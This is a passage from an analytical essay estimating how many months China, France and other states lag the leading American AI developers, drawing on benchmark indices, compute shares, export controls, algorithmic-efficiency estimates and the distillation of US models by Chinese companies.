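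The two indices reward different skills. Kimi K3 is best at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and at short coding problems. Together these make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability.

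If the leader pulls away by automating AI research, the argument about takeoff depends on how far the followers lag in AI research, which neither measure quite captures. Kimi K3's record there is hard to interpret. It matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, which makes experiments faster and cheaper, but that is only one part of a researcher's job.

Easy tests make followers look closer than they are. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. Such tests are saturated, meaning that the models score too close to the maximum for the results to show how far apart they are. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

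PortBench is also private, so developers cannot train for it. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 would be about two months behind instead of eight. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

At least one strong Chinese result did not come from training for a known test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives results from a fully private test of office work, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents from large collections of files. Kimi K3 came second with 1,543 points, just behind Fable 5 with 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,501. It took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have needed more computing to get this result.

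Some reports give the gap in points or percent, which can make it sound negligible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its evidence is Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points or 2.7 percent. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If every score were 1,000 points lower, the same difference would be more than 8 percent. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

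In the same data, 39 points is about five months of progress at the American leader's recent pace. The leader had 1,405 points in February 2025 and gained 98 over the next 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. The gap that Stanford describes as closed is roughly the same size as the one that Epoch and CAISI report as a lag of several months.

The same caution applies to the percentages in the news, because how much time a few percent represents depends on how fast the leader is moving. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

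All of these measurements leave out models that companies have built but not released. scaling01 notes, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the company's staff were using Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, though that may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced it on April 7, and Fable 5, a public model that scaling01 estimates is nearly as capable, followed on June 9. Comparing only public models would date this capability to June and could understate a follower's lag by up to three and a half months. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 suspects that they spend less time on safety testing before release, which might make the true gap another month longer.

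The lag between publicly released models is the right measure for a ministry choosing software. It is probably too short for premise 2, because a takeoff would start inside a company, with models that the public may not have seen.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

China is clearly closer than it was in early 2024, when its best models had yet to match the year-old GPT-4. The record since then is mixed. On the ECI, the lag fell from about eight months at the end of 2025 to about five with Kimi K3 in July 2026, but Epoch's open-weight lag grew from three months to four. On Arena, the American lead over China grew from five points in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, to 39 in March 2026. Raschka calculates lags for leading Chinese releases of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests a decline, though based on only three models. *Kimi K3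 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder on cyber capability, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

Some of this movement may be cyclical. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each era, a leading company finds a new method and moves ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Using benchmarks suited to each era, they found that open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. That is good evidence that followers are getting faster at copying. But the leader keeps improving its models in the meantime, so matching its first model sooner need not mean a shorter lag behind its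 current one.

Forecasts from trend lines differ widely. scaling01's trends show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Mozilla's figures imply that open models would catch up in about 11 months, because their task length doubles every 3.9 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag may grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

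One of these forecasts, made by scaling01 in July, extended the Chinese ECI trend and predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave dates in late December 2026. By October, about six and a half months after the announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, above Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated almost equal to Mythos Preview. Kimi may do less well on the ECI than on the Progress Index, but this is some evidence that the forecast based on the overall Chinese trend was too pessimistic about China.

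The lag has probably shortened during 2026, though not by enough to say that it will keep shrinking. The capability gap could be growing even as the lag shortens. The best public score on the Progress Index rose by about 14 points between early June and the start of September 2026, and by 31 points in the next three months. If a point means the same amount of progress throughout the scale, a follower three months behind had about twice as much progress to make up in December as in September.

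These lags are also weak evidence of what would happen if the leader slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that some Chinese capability comes from American models, chips and expertise. A follower that relies on these would progress more slowly if the leader stopped, which is also an assumption in Gan's model.

### The states further behind

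Among the trailing states with comparable measurements, France has the best recent scores. Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains its own models, scored 1,416 points on Arena in March 2026. The top American score was 1,405 in February 2025, so Mistral was about a year behind. It was eight points behind DeepSeek and 81 points ahead of Meta, which spends far more on AI. Arena voters would prefer the best American model to Mistral's about 62 percent of the time.

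The ECI has an older result for France. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9, close to the 134.1 of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That suggests a lag of a little over six months at release, although the uncertainty range for Mistral's score is about 125 to 136. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 139. France may have fallen further behind between 2025 and 2026, or the two indices may measure different things.

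In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a follower a year behind has barely begun when the leader finishes, so premise 2 holds for France if takeoff is that fast. But France's position is much closer to China's than to a country's with no serious models. So if takeoff lasts many years, it would be odd to count China and ignore France.

The United Arab Emirates' current position is harder to judge, because the score for its model Falcon-40B dates from 2023. The government-backed Technology Innovation Institute trained the model from scratch and released it that May. It scored about 102 on the ECI, compared with about 126 for GPT-4 and about 117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it was behind a generation of American models that had been public since late 2022.

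Britain's lag depends on what counts as a British model. Epoch's comparison of China and the United States lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, because the company has its headquarters in London. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest score of any model in late 2025, so by that classification Britain has no building lag. But an American company owns Google DeepMind, and Epoch's more recent data lists the same models as American only. For premise 3, which government can give orders to the parent company probably matters more than where the laboratory is.

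A model's base matters for a similar reason. A high score for one of the Russian products built on Qwen would mostly measure Alibaba's ability, so the home-grown GigaChat is a better guide to what Russia can build. The Higher School of Economics' estimate for Russia is an expert judgment about a whole field, so it is less precise than a lag measured on an index. Switzerland trained its national model from scratch. A public consortium there used public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. This shows that a small state can train its own model, but not how good the model is.

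Access lags are much shorter and vary less. Any state with enough servers can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts it about three months behind the best public model. There is no lag where American companies sell their newest models, as long as they keep selling them. Servers are a constraint because Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

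The table gives each state's lag in building models and its lag in access through open weights alone. A blank means evidence is missing, and the state could be closer to the frontier or further from it than the states listed next to it. Iran and North Korea are blank even for access, because open weights are of little use without the hardware to run them.

| State | Best model with a comparable score | Trained its own base model? | Building lag | Access lag through open weights |
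|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Yes | 2 to 8 months, depending on the test | About 3 months |
| France | Mistral's best model on Arena (March 2026) | Yes | About 12 months | About 3 months |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon-40B (2023) | Yes | | About 3 months |
| Russia | | GigaChat yes; T-Pro 2.0 and MTS's model use Qwen | 3 to 5 years (expert estimate) | About 3 months |
| South Korea | | | | About 3 months |
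| India | | | | About 3 months |
| Japan | | | | About 3 months |
| Iran | | | | |
| North Korea | | | | |

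## How compute and better algorithms set the lag

A state's building lag depends mostly on how much computing power, or compute, its developers have and how well they use it. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and all other countries together have less than a fifth of the world's total. At recent rates of progress, having a seventh of the leader's compute puts a state roughly six to nine months behind, and having a hundredth puts it 15 to 22 months behind. Better methods let followers reach an old capability with far fewer chips, but they also help the leaders, so they do not close the gap by themselves.

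### Who has the chips

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An older Epoch AI count, which covered large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, put China's share at 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI, according to the same count. The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that China's share has fallen.

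Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, serves as a common unit for adding up different kinds of chips.

A government may not control the chips on its territory. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so counting chips by location leaves out some of the compute they can use.

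The size of individual data centers also matters, because a large training run needs many chips working closely together. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Frontier developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so their total spending is the best guide. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A single run presumably costs much less than the quarterly total, which also covers experiments and serving customers. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency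 and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Almost any government could have paid for GPT-3, but few could match a company that now spends close to $40 billion a year.

### What export controls do

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million).

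Huawei's most immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent. Chinese factories also lack the advanced machines that print the smallest transistors, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

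China has far more compute than Huawei alone could supply, because it also buys and smuggles foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The effect of the controls also depends on how strictly Washington applies them. *Geopolitical race*, an unsigned overview on molodetz.nl, reports that in January 2026 the US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China an amount of AI computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

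Low revenue, as well as export controls, probably contributes to China's chip shortage. The country's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without export controls, they would struggle to buy as many chips as their American rivals. However, the Chinese government could make up some of the difference, and the chip shortage may itself be holding down revenue by limiting how many customers the companies can serve.

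The effect of chip export controls on Russia is harder to judge. Western governments have restricted chip sales to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it has no chipmaker comparable to Huawei. The controls must make large data centers slower and more expensive to build there. But Russia has also lost engineers and access to foreign finance, and Kiselev attributes its stagnation to politics. If that is right, lifting the controls would not make Russia competitive in AI.

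### The same capability with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 9,000 chips to train in 2024 would take 3,000 in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Effective compute is a developer's actual compute multiplied by its gain in efficiency, so in this example 1,000 chips in 2026 would provide as much effective compute as 9,000 did in 2024.

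For several years, the standard estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.8 a year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3x a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this price-based estimate as 3.22x, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54x to 6.75x.

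Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached similar capabilities with different amounts of compute, and found rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked for the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its headline figure is 60x a year, though the author's overall guess is 20x.

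Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, now guesses 10x a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. Ho's review of the evidence, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains why the range is so wide. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy too soon to track a long trend. Comparing a single pair of models can also give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

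The usual estimates may also be too high. According to Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 study wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Better data may explain much of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares open datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, and finds that most of the improvement came from collecting and filtering data better. This helps followers, who can download open datasets. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection of its training data.

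### Who gains from better algorithms

When training becomes more efficient, followers can afford capabilities that only the leaders had before. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a system to classify 93 percent of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. But the same improvements also let leaders reach new capabilities without spending more, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

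If everyone gets the same improvements, whoever spends most will reach each new capability first. The leaders can extend their advantage by raising their spending faster or keeping their best methods secret. They can also give up that advantage by publishing their models' weights.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho considers whether developers could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Ho doubts that they could do so by inventing better methods than the leaders, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying the leaders' methods doesn't help followers very much either. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, but leaders can copy followers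 too. Ho thinks distillation helps followers more than inventing or copying methods, though probably not enough to make up the whole tenfold difference.

Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting the model during training, to find out which had produced the gains in efficiency. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

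The gain from switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute used for large models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. The paper puts the combined gain at a factor of 3,360. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, it might be only 20.

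Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, a factor of 3,360 works out to 2.1x a year, and a factor of 20 to 1.3x a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware. A trailing state with serious ambitions would train larger models than the tiny ones behind the lower figure. But the paper's figures imply that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly with the 0.35 power of compute, so a developer with one hundredth of the leader's compute would get only about a fifth of the gain. Its hundredfold disadvantage in chips would then be a 500-fold disadvantage in effective compute, measured against the old design.

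The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that these estimates extrapolate the results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Leaders still plausibly gain more, and they can also see which ideas work at scale. A small laboratory might test a new design, find little benefit and abandon it, even though it would have been very valuable in a model a thousand times larger. Restricting a country's chips could therefore slow its progress in algorithms too.

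### Turning a compute ratio into months

Suppose that the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and that both grow by a factor of g each year. The follower today is where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. If that was τ years ago, then g^τ = R, so the lag in years is

τ = ln(R) / ln(g)

If compute quadruples and efficiency triples each year, g is 12. The lag is then about 1.9 years with R = 100 and about 0.9 years with R = 10. The compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1x a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth for the largest models at about 5x a year.

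The table gives the lag in months for different rates of algorithmic progress, always assuming that compute quadruples each year.

| Leader's advantage in compute (R) | No gain in efficiency (g = 4) | Efficiency up 3x a year (g = 12) | Efficiency up 10x a year (g = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 40 months | 22 months | 15 months |
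| 1,000 | 60 months | 33 months | 22 months |

The formula predicts China's lag fairly well. The national totals give an R of about seven. R can be higher between companies, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With g at 12, the predicted lag is nine to 11 months. Epoch AI measured an average of seven months, which would fit if efficiency improves by nearly 10x a year, or if it improves by 3x a year and Chinese developers shorten their lag by learning from American models. The measured lag therefore isn't enough to settle the dispute about algorithmic progress.

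Because the formula uses logarithms, large changes in compute have modest effects on the lag. Halving R shortens it by only 3.3 months when g is 12. Losing the third of its compute that smugglers supplied would put China about two months further behind. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same raw speed, so three million of them would have raised China's stock at the end of 2025 from roughly two million H100-equivalents to five million. With American compute unchanged, that would have shortened the lag by about four months. Export controls can therefore change China's lag by months, which would matter a great deal in a short takeoff. A state with a thousandth of America's compute could double its supply and still be two and a half years behind.

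Faster progress shortens a follower's lag but does not improve its position in a takeoff. If g rose from 12 to 144, a follower with one hundredth of the leader's compute would go from 22 months behind to 11, but it would still have one hundredth of the compute. A takeoff that requires effective compute to grow a millionfold would also take half as long, 2.8 years instead of 5.6, so the follower's lag would still be exactly a third of the takeoff. In this simple model, the compute ratio determines how much of the takeoff the follower goes through alongside the leader, regardless of the speed of progress.

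All of this assumes that leader and follower grow at the same rate, which may stop being true once AI does much of the research. A leader could use its best models to improve its own methods and keep the results secret. Ho thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. If the leader's effective compute grew 40x a year while the follower's grew 12x, a tenfold gap in effective compute would become more than a hundredfold in two years.

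A state with few chips has better prospects if it only wants to reach a fixed capability the leader has already achieved. If it has one hundredth of the compute the leader used and never adds more, it must wait until efficiency has improved a hundredfold. That takes ln(100)/ln(a) years, where a is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The wait is 4.2 years at 3x a year and 2.0 years at 10x.

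| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Time to make up a hundredfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x | 6.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8x | 4.5 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median of direct comparisons | 10x | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10x | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, headline figure | 60x | 1.1 years |

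The wait would be shorter for a state that spends the same amount on chips each year instead of keeping the same ones. Hardware performance per dollar improves by about 1.4x a year, which cuts the wait to 3.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and 1.7 years if it improves 10x. The wait would be longer if most efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

If transformative AI arrives in two years, a state with one hundredth of the leader's compute might by then be able to train models about as good as the leader's are today. Those models would be useful in many ways, but the state would still be behind, as premise 2 predicts.

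### When rich and poor models converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that additional compute will stop making much difference, at least for some kinds of ability. Having a hundred times as much compute would then be less of an advantage. They compare a poor developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a rich one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both developers, hardware improves by 1.4x a year and algorithms by 2.8x.

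Their main measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. It falls as effective compute C grows:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Loss never falls below 1.7, however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rich developer approaches this floor first, but the poor one keeps moving toward it as hardware and algorithms improve, so the difference in their losses eventually disappears.

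By the paper's formula, the difference grows to a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the rich developer is spending 70 times as much as the poor one. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the rich developer is spending about 340,000 times as much.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that take little compute to run, the best have been catching up with the best models overall. But for models that take little compute to train, the data are sparse and the gap may be constant or growing. The theory also describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as leading models increasingly do. They add that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability, especially when two systems compete.

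*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, shows that whether rich and poor developers' models converge depends on the measure. It proves that their scores always converge if the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. This holds even if the rich developer's compute grows exponentially faster, as long as the poor developer's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially.

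On a measure with no upper limit, the models converge only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (the proof also requires the measure to grow fairly smoothly). Most unlimited measures in use rise faster than that, so the gap on them may stay constant or grow forever.

The gap between a leading model and a trailing one can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong, and that the leader gets 1 percent of steps wrong and the follower 2 percent. The leader then has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and the follower a 34-step task. Some years later, the leader gets 0.01 percent of steps wrong and the follower 0.1 percent. The difference in their success rates on a single step has shrunk from one percentage point to 0.09, but the leader now has an even chance of finishing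 a task of about 6,900 steps, and the follower only about 690. A user would hardly notice the difference on a single step but would notice it at once when handing over a month of work.

Many useful abilities probably have a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, in which any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A stronger program no longer helps someone beat human players, though it still helps against other programs.

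Premise 2 is mostly about situations like the second. Countries that fight, compete for markets or attack each other's computer networks need to do better than their rivals, and a small difference may decide who wins. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a winner-takes-all contest the model with more compute may always win, even as the two models become almost equally good. They draw a similar distinction for export controls, which would only delay a rival on abilities with a ceiling but could hold it back permanently on abilities without one.

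Timing also limits how much convergence helps trailing states. The theorems describe what happens eventually, after the gap has first widened. In the example with the $1,000 developer, it widened for more than three years. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, trailing states could face it around the time they are furthest behind.

Convergence matters more for dangers that depend on an absolute level of ability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. The leaders will probably reach that level first, but efficiency gains would later let developers in many other countries reach it too, and their governments would then have to regulate them. An agreement between the United States and China could delay this by slowing the leaders down, but it would not bind developers in other countries, who could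 use the methods once they were public.

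## How followers learn from the leader's models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, probably cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, enough to take months off China's lag. It helps a state with few chips and researchers much less, because copied answers are only the start of training a competitive model. Chinese companies have distilled American models on a very large scale, but experts disagree about how much this contributed to their progress.

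### How distillation works

A developer starts with a set of prompts, from physics problems to whole programming projects. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the answers along with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get. It then discards bad answers, for example by running the code to check that it works, and trains the weaker model, called the student, on the rest.

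In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts each stored answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's actual words more likely. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, it minimizes

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A student that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per token, and one that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

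In the original 2015 version of distillation, the student learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These convey more than the teacher's text alone because they show which other tokens were almost as likely. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. Most of them now also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning or show only a summary.

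Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. The student model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behavior that scores well. A teacher model can set the tasks or grade the attempts, but the student must generate the attempts itself. According to Interconnects, generating them takes most of the computing power used in this stage.

Imitation alone works badly on long tasks, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes. The student has examples only of situations the teacher got into, so after a mistake it may have nothing to imitate. If it has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it will on average get about 5 percent of the steps wrong in a ten-step task and 37 percent in a 100-step task. Reinforcement learning gives the student practice at recovering.

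### What it achieves

Early attempts to learn from a leader's models had poor results. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters thought these models were competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They picked up its confident style but not its knowledge. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating proprietary ones.

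The DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025) showed that distillation works much better when the student can learn from the teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples produced with R1, its own reasoning model, and another by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. The table compares the two, along with smaller students, on competition mathematics (AIME), easier competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

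| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 32 billion, own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 14 billion, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the 7-billion-parameter student did better at mathematics than the 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher. It did worse on the science questions, probably because they depend more on knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

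R1's makers had access to all of its reasoning. *The Distillation Game*, a paper from May 2026, tested what a very weak student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, could learn from commercial models. Training on questions and answers alone brought the student to 3 percent on a set of school-level word problems, while training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models brought it to between 52 and 55 percent. On the harder MATH problems, training on questions and answers brought it to 11 percent, and training on the commercial models' reasoning brought it to only 12 to 16 percent. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full version. OpenAI also found that students learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

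Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer nearly match a leading model's broad capabilities with several times less compute. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so it presumably accounts for only part of that reduction.

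If effective compute grows 12x a year, the formula for converting compute ratios into months implies that a threefold compute saving shortens a follower's lag by 5.3 months and a fivefold saving by 7.8 months. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about six months behind with a threefold saving, instead of 11.

### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. MiniMax switched nearly half its queries to a new Anthropic model within 24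 hours of its release.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June to Alibaba. According to ThePrint, Anthropic then attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the company. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its responses.

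OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an effort, begun in early July, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

The US government has mostly responded with warnings. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI secrets (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defenses and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, Lokmat Times reported. The State Department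 told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (MeriTalk). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. But by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

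Beijing has answered more fully than the companies. China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had accused US AI firms of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle (2026), in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' use of OpenAI's models, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions about its use of Google's and Meta's.

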